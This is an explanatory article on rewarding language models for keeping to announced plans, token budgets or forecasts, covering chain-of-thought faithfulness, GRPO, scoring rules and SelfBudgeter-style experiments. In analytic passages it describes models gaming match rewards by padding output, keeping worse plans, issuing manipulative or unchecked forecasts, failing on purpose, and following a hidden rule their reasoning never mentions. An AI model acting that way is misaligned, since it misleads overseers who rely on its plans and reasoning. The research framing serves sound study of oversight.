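# AI models that announce a plan and are rewarded for keeping to it

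## What it means to announce a plan and be held to it

A language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Developers often have such a model state something about its work before it starts: how long the answer will be, which steps it will take, what it has decided, or whether it will succeed. They may then hold the model to that statement, for instance by rewarding it during training when what follows matches the statement. They do this mostly for practical reasons. A user who sees a length estimate knows how long to wait, and a programmer who sees a plan can object before the model changes any files. But people who supervise AI systems also read plans and reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, so it matters to them whether the reasoning a model writes after committing itself still affects the result or is only filler.

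### Writing and training

A model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and each token becomes part of the input for the next. An announcement at the top of a response is therefore input to everything below it, even if nobody enforces it.

Chain of thought is reasoning text that a model writes before its answer or action. A model performs a limited amount of computation per token, so writing out intermediate results can help by giving later tokens something to build on. At first, users got chains of thought by asking for them. Current reasoning models learn in training to write one, and the caller can often cap its length, as *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (2026) describes.

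That training uses reinforcement learning. The model makes several attempts at a problem (rollouts), a program or a second model gives each attempt a score (the reward), and an update makes high-scoring attempts more likely. Often the reward depends only on the final answer, but *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) reports that such rewards were enough to bring out backtracking and self-questioning in the chain of thought.

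A common version is GRPO, short for group relative policy optimization. Shao and colleagues introduced it in 2024, and the Chinese company DeepSeek used it to train its reasoning model R1, as *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) recounts. GRPO judges each attempt against the other attempts on the same problem. In the form that *Smaller Models are Natural Explorers for Policy-Level Diversity in GRPO* (2026) gives, the quantity that drives the update is

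advantage = (reward − group mean) / (group standard deviation + ε),

where ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. Suppose four attempts earn 1, 1, 0 and 0. The mean and the standard deviation are both 0.5, so the advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1. If all four earn 1, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

If two of four correct attempts earn a bonus of 0.1 for keeping to an announcement, the four score 1.1, 1.1, 1 and 1, and the advantages are again +1, +1, −1 and −1. So on problems that a model always solves, a small bonus for keeping to the announcement influences training as strongly as correctness does on other problems.

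### What a model can announce

The simplest announcement is a token budget. In *SelfBudgeter* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2025), the model writes a number in a budget field and then writes a solution of about that length.

A list of steps is more familiar to anyone who has used a coding agent, a model that reads files, edits them and runs commands. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) gives a typical example: "I'll read the config, then update the handler, then run the tests".

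A stated decision commits the model to all or most of an outcome. The driving model in *WorkDrive* (2026) writes its reasons, names a manoeuvre, then draws the path the car should take.

Last, a model can forecast whether it will succeed. It can make an announced budget, plan or decision come true by keeping to it, but it can't directly control whether its work will turn out right.

### What can hold the model to it

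An announced plan constrains a model least when it is merely present in the context, the text the model can read as it writes. Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, passed each agent's plan to an ordinary control loop that picks one action at a time, and the agents often departed from the plan. An explicit instruction to follow the plan constrains the model somewhat more. *From Plan to Action* (2026) reports that coding agents performed better when they were periodically reminded of the plan.

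Software can go further and prevent the model from departing from its plan. In another arm of their study, Oota and colleagues had the model name one of four ways of planning, and a fixed program then passed the task to an executor built for that way. The system in *Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents* (2026) both enforces a plan and checks a forecast. It plays the planned moves in a simulation and in the real game, compares the predicted screen with the actual one after each move, and halts at the first difference. But the agent can still bypass the check by playing the game directly, so the plan is enforced only if the agent chooses to use the system.

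A match reward is a training reward that rises when behaviour agrees with the announcement. Li and colleagues give the lowest length reward to any response that misses its budget by more than a set fraction. *WorkDrive* scores whether the path curves the way the named manoeuvre implies. *Commit2Drive* (2026) notes that data, losses and rewards encourage consistency, while guarantees have come mainly from rule-based executors. A match reward does not prevent a model from departing from its announced plan after training ends.

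How a model is held to its plan also affects what an observer can learn when the model keeps it. If software prevents the model from departing from the plan, an observer who sees the steps completed in order learns about the software and almost nothing about the model. An agent can also faithfully execute a plan that suits the task badly, so Oota and colleagues score plan quality separately from plan adherence (the degree to which the steps taken are the steps announced).

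### Three questions that come apart

Writers on this subject often run together three questions:

- Did the behaviour match the announcement?
- Did the reasoning written after the announcement affect the outcome?
- Was the announcement an accurate forecast?

A coding agent asked to fix a login function that fails one test might announce five steps: read the login code, write a smaller test that reproduces the bug, edit the code, run all the tests, and add a line to the changelog. It might also predict that the failing test will pass.

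In one run, the agent carries out all five steps of its plan in order, with a paragraph of reasoning before each. A researcher deletes the paragraphs, reruns the agent, and gets the same edit. The test still fails. The agent followed its plan, but its reasoning had no effect on the edit, and its forecast that the test would pass was wrong.

In another run, the agent reads the code, writes that an expired certificate must be to blame, abandons its listed plan and replaces the certificate. When the researcher deletes the paragraph containing this diagnosis, the agent edits the login code instead, so the written reasoning affected what the agent did. The diagnosis was wrong, though, and the run ends with the plan abandoned and the test failing.

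Alternatively, the agent reads the code, changes one line, runs the tests and stops. The failing test passes, as predicted, but the agent skipped two of its five planned steps, and its reasoning did not affect the edit. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich measure such departures as one minus the share of planned steps that appear in the action log in the planned order. They compare broad types of action, such as reading and writing, and this run would score 1 − 3/5 = 0.4.

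A log is enough to check whether a model's action matched its stated reasoning, but establishing that the reasoning influenced the action requires editing it and watching what the model does next. *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (2026) runs both kinds of test, because an edit cannot show whether the original text described the action correctly. On the match test, a model named AutoVLA went the way it had stated, left or right, in 187 of 202 scenes. Another model, Alpamayo-1.5, did so in 71 of 155, no better than chance.

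Training can also reward either a match between the plan and the action or the plan's influence on the action. *WorkDrive* rewards a match. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (2026) describes rewarding a model when its written reasoning raises its confidence in the path it then chooses, which is closer to rewarding influence.

Matching and forecasting are harder to separate when the forecast concerns the model's own conduct. A model that announces 800 tokens and writes 800 has both kept a budget and predicted a length. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Anscombe, Gertrude Elizabeth Margaret (1919–2001)* (1998) retells an example from the philosopher that helps distinguish the two. A shopper carries a list of things to buy, and a detective who follows him lists what he puts in his basket. If a list doesn't match the basket, the shopper corrects the basket, while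 the detective corrects the list.

A reward for matching the announced length can teach a model either to announce the length it would have written anyway or to lengthen or shorten its text to fit the announcement. GRPO can produce either result because it makes the whole attempt, including the announcement, more or less probable, and both behaviors earn the same reward. Telling them apart requires comparing the announcement with attempts in which nothing holds the model to it. If the model writes 300 tokens in those attempts but 800 after announcing 800, it complied with its budget and did not predict its length.

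### Causal reliance, post-hoc reasoning and filler

Causal reliance is how much the answer or action changes when someone changes or removes the text before it. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023) established the approach to measuring it, which was to cut chains of thought short, insert mistakes, reword them, or replace them with dots. Reliance varies a great deal with the task. In the cutting test, the chain of thought changed the answer more than 60% of the time on a set of algebra problems and less than 10% of the time on three sets of school science questions.

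Liu, Williams-King and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Pathological Chain-of-Thought in Reasoning Models*, put it on a scale. Let p be the probability of the model's answer given its own chain of thought, and q the probability of the same answer after an intervention. The score is

(log p − log q) / −(log p + log q).

For the Necessity score, the intervention is an instruction to skip the reasoning. For Substantivity, it replaces the reasoning with reasoning of the same length from an unrelated task. If p is 0.9, the score is 0.91 when q falls to 0.1 and zero when q stays at 0.9. The score rises steeply at first, reaching 0.36 when q falls only to 0.8, so a middling score doesn't necessarily mean the model relies heavily on its reasoning.

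The choice of edit also matters. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) tested five models on four tasks. Removing the reasoning changed at most a fifth of the answers in 18 of the 20 combinations. Yet on one task, spotting anachronisms, a misleading chain of thought overturned more than half of every model's answers, even though the models did not need the text to answer. *Mapping Faithful Reasoning in Language Models* (Li, Damianou and colleagues, 2025) points out that a strong reaction to edits is limited evidence, because the model may also be relying on computation that never appears in the text.

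Post-hoc reasoning is reasoning that a model writes after the outcome is certain, and that justifies the outcome without helping to produce it. *Post-Reasoning* (2026) makes its models' reasoning post-hoc by design. The models must state the result first and justify it afterwards, and the user can cut off the justification without changing the answer. Post-hoc reasoning is harder to identify in an ordinary chain of thought, which comes before the answer, because the answer can be certain long before the model writes it down. Lanham and colleagues warn that the order of the text does not show what caused what.

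Filler is text that someone could remove, or replace with unrelated text, without changing the outcome. Text can pass one of these tests and fail the other. In *Reading Between the Dots*, Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026) put strings of dots or counting sequences between a question and its answer. On systems of equations, DeepSeek V3's accuracy rose from 31% to 61%. The content of the filler hardly mattered, as long as it was not a scrambled sequence, but without any filler the model got half as many answers right. (Lanham and colleagues had found no such gain in 2023, with an older model.) So a claim that a passage is filler is incomplete unless it specifies whether removing the passage or replacing it leaves the outcome unchanged. The experiment also shows that filler need not be post-hoc, since the model was still working out the answer while it processed the dots.

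Post-hoc text can also be true. A model may work out 17 × 6 internally as 60 + 42 and then write that out. The text is correct and accurately describes how the model got the answer, but the answer did not depend on it. Liu and colleagues deliberately built a model of this type by giving it the correct answer in the prompt and training it to write the original, verified reasoning anyway. *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) found that unfaithful reasoning was more common on questions where the model's initial belief was weak, whereas answers that stayed the same with and without the reasoning came mostly where that belief was strong. It is therefore risky to use unchanged answers as a stand-in for unfaithful reasoning, or the reverse.

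A plan leaves details open, so what a model writes after announcing one isn't always post-hoc. The plan "Edit the login code", for example, doesn't specify which line to edit, so the model has to work that out before making the edit. The philosopher Michael Bratman made this point about people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) describes his view that plans are typically partial, that people fill them in as circumstances change, and that a plan is a starting point for further reasoning about means. A language model's plans have the same gaps, whether or not the model has intentions. A paragraph is post-hoc if it defends the order of the plan's steps after the model has fixed that order, but not if it works out how to carry out a step or discovers that the step is a bad idea.

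How much a model still has to decide after announcing a plan depends on what it announced. If it announced a decision such as "turn left", only the path remains to be worked out, and any later argument for turning left is suspect because the model has already committed to it. If it announced a token budget, the whole answer is still open, but the model may pad its answer to match the budget. For example, a model that announced 800 tokens and solved the problem in 300 would have to write another 500 tokens after finishing the work.

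## What theory predicts when matching is rewarded

A developer who rewards a model for keeping to its announcement usually goes on rewarding it for doing the task. The total reward is then

R = T + λM,

where T is the task reward (say 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one), M is a match score between 0 and 1, and λ sets how much matching counts relative to success.

A model can raise M by forecasting its behaviour better, by changing its behaviour to fit the forecast, or by announcing something easy to meet. Suppose that without a reward for matching, it writes about 300 tokens on easy problems and 900 on hard ones. It can learn to tell the two apart and announce 300 or 900. It can announce 600 every time and pad or cut its work to fit. Or it can announce "between 100 and 2,000 tokens" and write as before. All three earn the full matching reward. The task reward discourages cutting,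 because a hard problem may need its 900 tokens, but it doesn't discourage padding that leaves the answer correct. Requiring a single number rules out the vague range, but vagueness is harder to rule out in plans, because almost any run would satisfy "look into the problem and fix it".

The score may also measure something cruder than matching. In *Plan Before Search*, Qian, Liang and colleagues (2026) trained search agents to split a question into sub-questions, then reason, search and summarise for each one. Their match score was the average word overlap between each planned sub-question and the reasoning written for it. When they rewarded this overlap directly, a small model began copying its plan word for word into its reasoning, and its training collapsed around step 90. Training stayed stable once they gave full marks to any overlap above 0.25, so that copying word for word brought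 no extra reward. They also gave the match reward only when the answer was entirely wrong.

### When the announced plan is no longer the best

Halfway through a task, an agent learns that its announced plan now succeeds with probability 0.4 and an alternative with probability 0.9. If departing from the plan forfeits the whole match score, the expected reward is 0.4 + λ for keeping the plan and 0.9 for switching. When λ is above 0.5, the agent gets more reward by keeping the worse plan, even though it gives up more than half of the successes it would have had by switching.

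The match reward also affects whether the alternative is worth investigating. Suppose the agent hasn't investigated it yet, and there is a one in four chance that the alternative succeeds with probability 0.9 and a three in four chance that it succeeds with probability 0.1. Its overall chance of success is 30%, so without investigating, the agent should keep its plan. With no match reward, investigating raises the expected reward by 1/4 × 0.5 = 0.125. At λ = 0.3 the gain is 1/4 × 0.2 = 0.05, and from λ = 0.5 upwards it is zero. The agent may still write a paragraph weighing the alternative, but no conclusion it reaches would make switching earn more than keeping the plan. Reasoning about how to carry out the next step keeps its value at every λ.

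An agent often loses less than λ by departing from its plan. If M is the share of planned steps carried out, an agent that has finished two of its five steps loses only 0.6λ by abandoning the rest, so it switches whenever λ is below about 0.83.

*Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) proves a related result about forecasters whose forecasts guide someone's decision. If the expected payoffs of any two actions differ by more than Δ, then adding a suitable forecast score worth at most Δ doesn't change which action the forecaster wants taken. By the same reasoning, a match reward never makes an agent keep a worse plan if λ is smaller than the smallest difference in probability of success between its options. Real tasks probably offer many alternatives that are better by only a percentage point or two,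 and any λ large enough to be useful will make the agent ignore them. But an agent that maximises its reward never gives up more than λ in probability of success to keep a plan.

A model can also avoid the dilemma by choosing its announcement with later changes in mind. Suppose plan A succeeds 80% of the time but needs a change of course in one run out of three, while plan B succeeds 75% of the time and never needs one. At λ = 0.3, plan A is worth 0.8 + 0.2 = 1.0 and plan B is worth 0.75 + 0.3 = 1.05. The model should announce plan B, and an observer would see it keep its plan every time.

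### Forecasts that change what they forecast

When the announcement is a probability, a natural match score is a scoring rule, which is a formula that grades a forecast against what happened. A rule is proper if forecasters get their best expected score by reporting the probability they believe, and strictly proper if every other report scores worse. The Brier rule, which is strictly proper, charges the squared difference between the forecast q and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not). For an event with true probability p, the expected loss is

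(q − p)² + p(1 − p).

An honest forecast makes the first term zero. The second term measures how unpredictable the event is. A weather forecaster can't change that, but a model forecasting its own work can. The expected penalty for an honest forecast is 0.25 when p is 0.5 and 0.09 when p is 0.9, so the model gains 0.16λ by becoming more predictable, in addition to any reward for succeeding more often. It would gain the same amount from the Brier score by moving p from 0.5 to 0.1 and failing reliably.

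A forecaster can also lower its expected loss by giving a false forecast that nobody checks. In an example that Boeken and colleagues adapt from earlier work, a decision-maker asks how likely each of two actions is to succeed, then takes the one with the higher forecast. The true probabilities are 0.5 and 0.25. If the forecaster reports them honestly, the decision-maker takes the first action, and the forecaster's expected loss is 0.25. If the forecaster instead gives the first action a probability of 0.2, the decision-maker takes the second, and the expected loss drops to about 0.19. The false forecast is never scored because nobody tries the first action. A model that explains why it rejected other plans is in a similar position, because the match score covers only the plan it announced.

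A prediction is performative if it influences what it predicts. In *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) describe this influence with a function f, where f(q) is the event's probability after the forecaster announces q. They call an announcement honest if q = f(q), meaning that it is accurate once made. They prove that for every strictly proper scoring rule, there are cases where the only honest announcement does not score best. When they draw f at random from a broad class of smooth functions, the best-scoring announcement is almost never honest, unless it gives some outcome a probability of zero.

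Suppose, for example, that the honest forecast of success is 0.7, and each extra percentage point of announced confidence raises the real chance of success by a fifth of a point, perhaps because the model persists for longer after a confident opening. Announcing 0.7 has an expected Brier loss of 0.210. Announcing 0.77 raises the real chance to about 0.71 and lowers the expected loss to 0.207. The forecast is now almost six points too high, but this error adds less to the expected loss than the more predictable outcome removes.

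There can also be several honest announcements. In Oesterheld and colleagues' example, an AI system predicts whether a bank will suffer a run, and depositors react to the prediction in such a way that a forecast of 10%, 60% or 90% would turn out accurate. The Brier loss is 0.24 for the 60% forecast and 0.09 for the other two. Among these honest forecasts, the system therefore does best by announcing either 10% or 90%, and it scores the same whether the bank is probably safe or will probably collapse.

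Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, had already shown that strictly proper rules fail to deter such manipulation in yes-or-no forecasts, and constructed a class of rules that deters it in a model with audits. Oesterheld and colleagues show that, if the forecaster's influence has a known limit, a rule can bring the best yes-or-no forecast as close to honesty as the designer likes, but it must penalise the same error exponentially more at some probabilities than at others. With three or more outcomes, no proper rule can bring the best forecast arbitrarily close to honesty.

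Both groups also propose ways to remove the reward for predictability. Oesterheld and colleagues suggest holding the outcome's probability fixed while adjusting the forecast, so that the forecaster gains nothing by moving the outcome. Boeken and colleagues estimate the unpredictable part of the score, p(1 − p), from repeated trials and remove it. For a language model, this would mean having it do the work several times from the same announcement. But neither method separates forecasting from compliance, because a model that pads its work to the announced length has no forecast error under either.

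### Whether the reward can favour deliberate errors

Since reliable failure is as predictable as reliable success, a model might learn to give an absurd answer and state zero confidence in it. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, worked out when this pays. Their models answer a question, state a confidence, and earn one point for a correct answer minus the Brier loss. If a model's best answer is right with probability p and it reports p honestly, its expected reward is

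p − λp(1 − p).

At λ = 1, the value they used, this equals p², which rises with p and is never below zero, the reward for a deliberate error. At λ = 2 it equals 2p² − p, which is negative whenever p is below 0.5. On any question it would probably get wrong, the model would then earn more by announcing a failure and failing on purpose.

Damani and colleagues prove that a weight of up to 1 is safe with the Brier rule, and that no weight makes the logarithmic rule safe, because its penalty for a confident error has no upper limit. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) derives the same maximum weight for the Brier rule. Its authors, Tan, Lin and colleagues, also trained models under unsafe rewards and found deliberate errors on some questions in practical datasets. Damani and colleagues had not seen such errors.

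In these studies the model states its confidence after answering, but the limit on λ also prevents a model that forecasts first from gaining by failing. If the model announces a probability of success q, its reward is 1 − λ(1 − q)² for success and −λq² for failure. The difference is 1 − λ(1 − 2q), which is never negative if λ is at most 1. At λ = 2, a model that had announced a 10% chance of success would get a higher reward by failing. The limit doesn't give a match score for plans the same protection, because a model can keep to its plan without succeeding. The agent that could switch from 0.4 to 0.9 keeps the worse plan even at λ = 0.6.

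### Which tokens the reward reinforces

The incentive arguments treat the model as if it chose whatever earns the most reward, but the result of training also depends on credit assignment, that is, on which tokens each reward is applied to.

GRPO normally gives every token in an attempt the same advantage. If two attempts contain the same correct 800-token solution, but the first announces 800 tokens and the second announces 300, their rewards are 1 + λ and 1. When they are scored together, their advantages are +1 and −1. The update makes the model more likely to announce 800 on this problem, which trains forecasting. It also makes the 800-token solution less likely after an announcement of 300, which trains compliance.

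Suppose the developer instead applies the match reward only to the announcement's tokens and the task reward only to the solution's tokens. Both solutions are correct, so their tokens have zero advantage and training changes only the announcement. But the model still conditions its solution on the announcement. If its solution lengths vary less after it announces 600 than after it announces 900, announcing 600 gets more reward on average and becomes more common. The model can therefore learn to make announcements that lead to predictable solutions, even though the match reward was never applied to them.

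In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) compared rewarding a model's answer and its stated confidence together with rewarding them separately. They prove that when a model is overconfident, and its confidence tends to be higher on correct answers, the update that improves accuracy partly opposes the one that improves calibration (the agreement between stated confidence and actual success). They therefore trained the reasoning and answer on correctness alone, and the confidence statement on calibration alone. Averaged over five mathematics benchmarks, their model got 60.8% of problems right, with a calibration error of 0.128. Without the separation, accuracy fell to 57.3% and the error rose to 0.258. The confidence statement comes after the answer and can't influence it, so the experiment doesn't show how well separation works for an announcement made at the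 start.

Joint credit can also improve forecasting less than it appears to. In *Think Through Uncertainty* (2026), the calibration reward rose and fell with the factual accuracy of the text. Models scored well on calibration mainly by making more correct claims, and training only slightly improved the fit between confidence and correctness. A match score may likewise rise because the work is easier or better executed, even if the announcements have not improved.

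Much of an agent's reward reinforces the reasoning it writes between the plan and the actions. *Resolving Action Bottleneck* (2026) found that actions made up less than 16% of the tokens its agents generated, so if every token gets equal credit, most of the training signal goes to reasoning text. When an agent is rewarded for carrying out a planned step, the reasoning just before it also becomes more probable, whether or not it influenced the step.

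The survey *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026) describes a finer method of assigning credit, VinePPO, which stops at a point in an attempt, generates several new continuations from there, and averages their rewards. The credit at that point is the attempt's actual reward minus this average. Once every continuation leads to the same reward, the remaining text earns zero credit, so the method would not reinforce reasoning written after the outcome is settled. It takes a lot of compute because it generates several extra continuations for every point it evaluates.

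### How useless text can survive training

The forum post *Vestigial reasoning in RL* argues that reinforcement learning often preserves reasoning the model no longer needs. Training makes everything in a high-scoring attempt more probable, including text that merely accompanied the right answer. The reasoning may help early in training. If the model later learns to find the answer in a single forward pass (one run of the network, which produces one token), the reasoning no longer affects the reward, so nothing removes it.

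The post's main evidence comes from a model trained to judge loan applications under a hidden rule, such as approving only Canadian applicants. The model usually wrote ordinary financial reasoning and didn't mention the rule. When it reasoned first, it followed the rule in 99.5% of cases. When Andy Arditi forced it to answer immediately, it still followed the rule in 73.6% of cases, or 81.3% with a prompt that didn't ask for reasoning. The post attributes this drop of 18 to 26 points to the unfamiliar format. That may be right, but we would also expect such a drop if the decision still depended partly on the reasoning. Replacing the reasoning with unrelated text of the same length would have kept the format and helped separate the two explanations.

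Other results from the same loan experiments support the idea that training preserves whatever correlates with reward. When the hidden rule depended on an attribute such as income, training tended to make the model mention that attribute more often if using it initially correlated with correct answers, and less often if using it initially correlated with wrong ones.

One commenter doubted that useless text would survive if training penalised length, rewarded only outcomes, and used the same kind of inputs as the test. The post's author agreed that a length penalty would probably remove it, but warned that the penalty might also lead the model to pack hidden information into fewer words. Another commenter pointed out that many problems are too hard for a single forward pass. The author replied that a model might work out steps 1 to 5 in one pass and 6 to 10 in the next, and still write out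 every step. Nobody in the discussion tested this.

Later work suggests that training sometimes removes unneeded text and sometimes leaves it in place. Singh, Singha and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Competence, Shrinking Reasoning*, found that models trained on a specific task eventually solved it without explicit reasoning. *Backtracking is Decorative* reports that removing an internal signal roughly halved how often models interrupted themselves with words such as "Wait", without changing their accuracy. In that case, training had left in text that did not make the models more accurate.

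Match rewards can weaken the pressure to remove such text. A length penalty always rewards a model for dropping a useless paragraph. A reward for hitting an announced length, such as the one in SelfBudgeter, does so only if the model also lowers its announcement. A reward for reasoning that resembles the plan can even encourage the model to add useless text, as happened when Qian and colleagues' model copied its plan.

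### Why theory cannot give the size of these effects

Damani and colleagues' theorem describes the behaviour that earns the most reward, but training may stop well short of it, so the theorem doesn't predict how a trained model will score. In their experiment on multi-step factual questions, adding the Brier term cut the calibration error from 0.37 to 0.03, while accuracy was 62.1%, compared with 63.0% for ordinary training. The theorem also applies to a different model that Ma and colleagues trained with the same reward, but that model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, was 32.8%, compared with 40.0% for ordinary GRPO.

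The other results depend on quantities that can't be derived from the reward. The frequency with which a match reward keeps an agent on a bad plan depends on how often plans go wrong midway and how much better the alternatives are. Forecasts drift from honesty by an amount that depends on how strongly the announcement affects the work. Oesterheld and colleagues simulated 948 cases with five possible outcomes and found an average distance of 0.10 between the announced and resulting probabilities, but they drew the forecaster's influence at random rather than measuring it in a language model.

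*Strangers to Themselves* (2026) found that training a model on records of its own behaviour, even without a match reward, can improve its self-prediction but also changes the behaviour it is supposed to predict. A match reward doesn't always hurt task performance. When Qian and colleagues removed theirs, the share of multi-step questions answered correctly fell by 1.7 percentage points in one model and 2.5 in another.

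## Training experiments in which models set their own token budget

Without special training, language models follow token budgets only loosely. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, asked Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to keep its reasoning to a given number of tokens on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. The model used an average of 433 tokens when asked for 256, 667 when asked for 512, and 735 when asked for 1,024. A larger model from the same family went from 397 tokens to 565 as the budget rose from 256 to 1,024. Accuracy barely changed in either model.

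Verma concludes that the length of a model's reasoning depends mainly on the problem. Quadrupling the requested length did make the smaller model's reasoning 70% longer, but the model didn't pad its text to reach 1,024 tokens. If a model pads after training on budgets, the training is the likely cause.

### Budgets set by the user

Aggarwal and Welleck (2025), in *L1*, trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters to write to a length stated in the prompt. Each training problem came with an instruction to think for some number of tokens, drawn at random between 100 and 4,000. For the version called L1-Exact, the reward was

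reward = (1 if the answer is correct, otherwise 0) − 0.0003 × |target − length|.

Missing the target by 1,000 tokens lowers the reward by 0.3. If the target is 800 tokens and the model can solve the problem in 300, its reward is 0.85 if it stops there and 1.0 if it writes another 500. Aggarwal and Welleck acknowledge that the reward pushes the model towards the target even when fewer tokens would be enough.

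On mathematics problems, L1-Exact's average length came within about 3% of the target, but the root-mean-square error, in which overshoots and undershoots don't cancel out, was 18%. On general-knowledge questions, which the training had not covered, even the average was off by 41%. Another 500 training steps brought the root-mean-square error on mathematics down to 10%, but slightly lowered accuracy at large budgets. Aggarwal and Welleck suspect accuracy fell because the stricter model had less freedom to write more on hard problems.

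At least some of the text that L1-Exact writes to fill a larger budget is useful. Its accuracy on mathematics rose steadily with the logarithm of response length, and words associated with checking and self-correction were about twice as frequent in 4,096-token responses as in 512-token ones, after adjusting for length. In one example, given 512 tokens, the model adds 104,976 to 186,624, gets 391,600 and gives a wrong answer. Given 3,600 tokens, it gets the correct sum (291,600), checks the square root and answers correctly.

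L1-Exact uses the same token budget on easy problems as on hard ones. Aggarwal and Welleck trained it for 120 more steps with a reward for staying under the target instead of hitting it. The result, L1-Max, often did better than L1-Exact with as few as half the tokens. This suggests that much of L1-Exact's text was unnecessary, although the extra training may also have helped.

Other designs differ in how heavily they penalize finishing early. *BudgetThinker* (Wen, Wu and colleagues, 2025) inserts eight markers into the text as the model writes, each showing how much of the budget remains. Its length reward falls with the square of the percentage by which an answer misses the budget, and 16 times as steeply above the budget as below it. With a budget of 1,000 tokens, a correct answer of 700 tokens loses about 0.01 of a possible 1, compared with 0.09 under L1-Exact's reward. The fine-tuning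 data was also meant to discourage padding. Each example's budget was the length of its answer rounded up to the next 50 tokens, so the model trained on solutions that ended when they were complete. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, the trained model stayed within its budget 80% of the time at 2,000 tokens and 97% of the time at 10,000.

Tian, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Mid-Training*, use a length reward that rises linearly and peaks at the requested length, so a response at 70% of the budget gets 70% of the reward. They lower the requested length as training proceeds, which limits how much text the model can add to earn more reward. *Efficient Reasoning on the Edge* (2026) describes a reward that penalizes a response only for exceeding the budget. It also warns that a penalty on chain-of-thought tokens alone is easy to game, presumably because a model can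 move its reasoning into the answer.

### How SelfBudgeter works

Unlike the models in these systems, SelfBudgeter's model chooses its own token budget. The budget covers the whole solution, including the reasoning, and a user who wants a particular length can fill in the budget field. Li and colleagues started from a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model that DeepSeek had trained on the outputs of its larger R1.

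Li and colleagues trained the model in two stages. They first fine-tuned it on 3,630 correct solutions, with each solution's actual length written in the budget field. This teaches the model to forecast length, because the budgets were taken from solutions that already existed. They then trained it with GRPO. A response in the wrong format gets a reward of −1. Any other response gets a match score, minus a penalty of 0.4 if the model announces more tokens than the starting model used to solve the same problem. The penalty doesn't apply to problems the starting model failed.

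The match score depends on a tolerance, α. For a budget b and a solution of length ℓ, a response that misses the budget by more than αb gets the minimum score, which is 0.5 for a correct answer and −0.5 for a wrong one. Within the tolerance, the score is

minimum + (maximum − minimum) × ½ × [1 + cos(π|ℓ − ℓ*| / 2αb)],

where the maximum is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The best length, ℓ*, is (1 − α)b for a correct answer and (1 + α)b for a wrong one. Li and colleagues wanted correct solutions to be short, and they wanted the model to think for longer on problems it was getting wrong. Even the worst correct answer, at 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.1, earns more than the best wrong one.

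With a tolerance of 0.2 and a budget of 1,000, the match scores are:

| Solution length | Correct answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| 700 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| 800 | 1.0 | −0.5 |
| 1,000 | 0.75 | −0.25 |
| 1,200 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 1,300 | 0.5 | −0.5 |

If a model announces a budget of 1,000 tokens and solves the problem in 700, it doubles its score by writing 100 more. A model that expects to be wrong has a reason to write even more. If length doesn't affect the probability p that the answer is right, the expected score is highest at 800 tokens when p is above one half, and at 1,200 when p is below it.

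A model can also earn the full score without padding. If it announces 875 tokens and writes 700, it earns 1.0, because 700 is 80% of 875.

The final version of SelfBudgeter also gives the model much less incentive to pad its answers than the table suggests. Its tolerance starts at 6.0 and falls linearly to 0.1. While the tolerance is above 1, no solution can be too short, and a correct one scores higher the shorter it is relative to its budget. The tolerance reaches 1 about 85% of the way through training, so padding a correct answer can raise its reward only in the last 15%. By the end, however, a correct solution with a budget of 1,000 tokens earns 1.0 if it is 900 tokens long and 0.5 if it is 899.

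### Whether the budgets were forecasts or targets

Li and colleagues give detailed figures on how closely an earlier variant kept to its announced budget. They fine-tuned this variant on GSM8K solutions and then trained it with a fixed tolerance of 0.2. Its solutions came within 50% of the budget on 97.65% of GSM8K problems and 95.82% of MATH problems (the larger set from which MATH-500 comes). The 50% margin is generous, since a solution of 500 to 1,500 tokens would match a budget of 1,000. Only 65.4% of the variant's responses came within 20%.

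Much of the agreement between solution length and budget on GSM8K came before the match reward. After fine-tuning alone, the model was within 50% of its budget on 85.82% of GSM8K problems, but on only 41.16% of MATH problems. The second stage made a large difference on MATH, but it also cut average length there from 3,043 tokens to 780. The improvement could therefore reflect better forecasts, solutions written to fit the budget, or solutions that had become more uniform in length and so easier to forecast.

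Li and colleagues filled in the budget field themselves, with numbers from 50 to 2,000, and measured the length of the model's solutions. These grew longer as the budget rose, so the number affected length even when the model had not chosen it. But they grew only moderately, whereas when the model chose the budget, each extra token it announced went with about one extra token of solution on MATH-500 and 0.8 on GSM8K. The simplest reading is that the model partly forecasts its length and partly complies with the number in the field.

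### What each part of the reward did

Li and colleagues trained versions of the model with some parts left out to see what each part contributed. The table gives accuracy and average length in tokens.

| Training reward | GSM8K | MATH-500 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 73.1%, 2,865 | 74.9%, 5,327 | 22.2%, 14,444 |
| Format and correctness | 84.6%, 1,258 | 76.3%, 3,123 | 20.0%, 11,095 |
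| The same plus match score | 82.9%, 2,151 | 78.0%, 3,109 | 15.6%, 4,672 |
| The same plus budget penalty | 84.3%, 1,263 | 76.7%, 2,983 | 21.1%, 7,263 |
| All parts (SelfBudgeter) | 84.1%, 1,232 | 78.5%, 2,327 | 21.1%, 4,288 |

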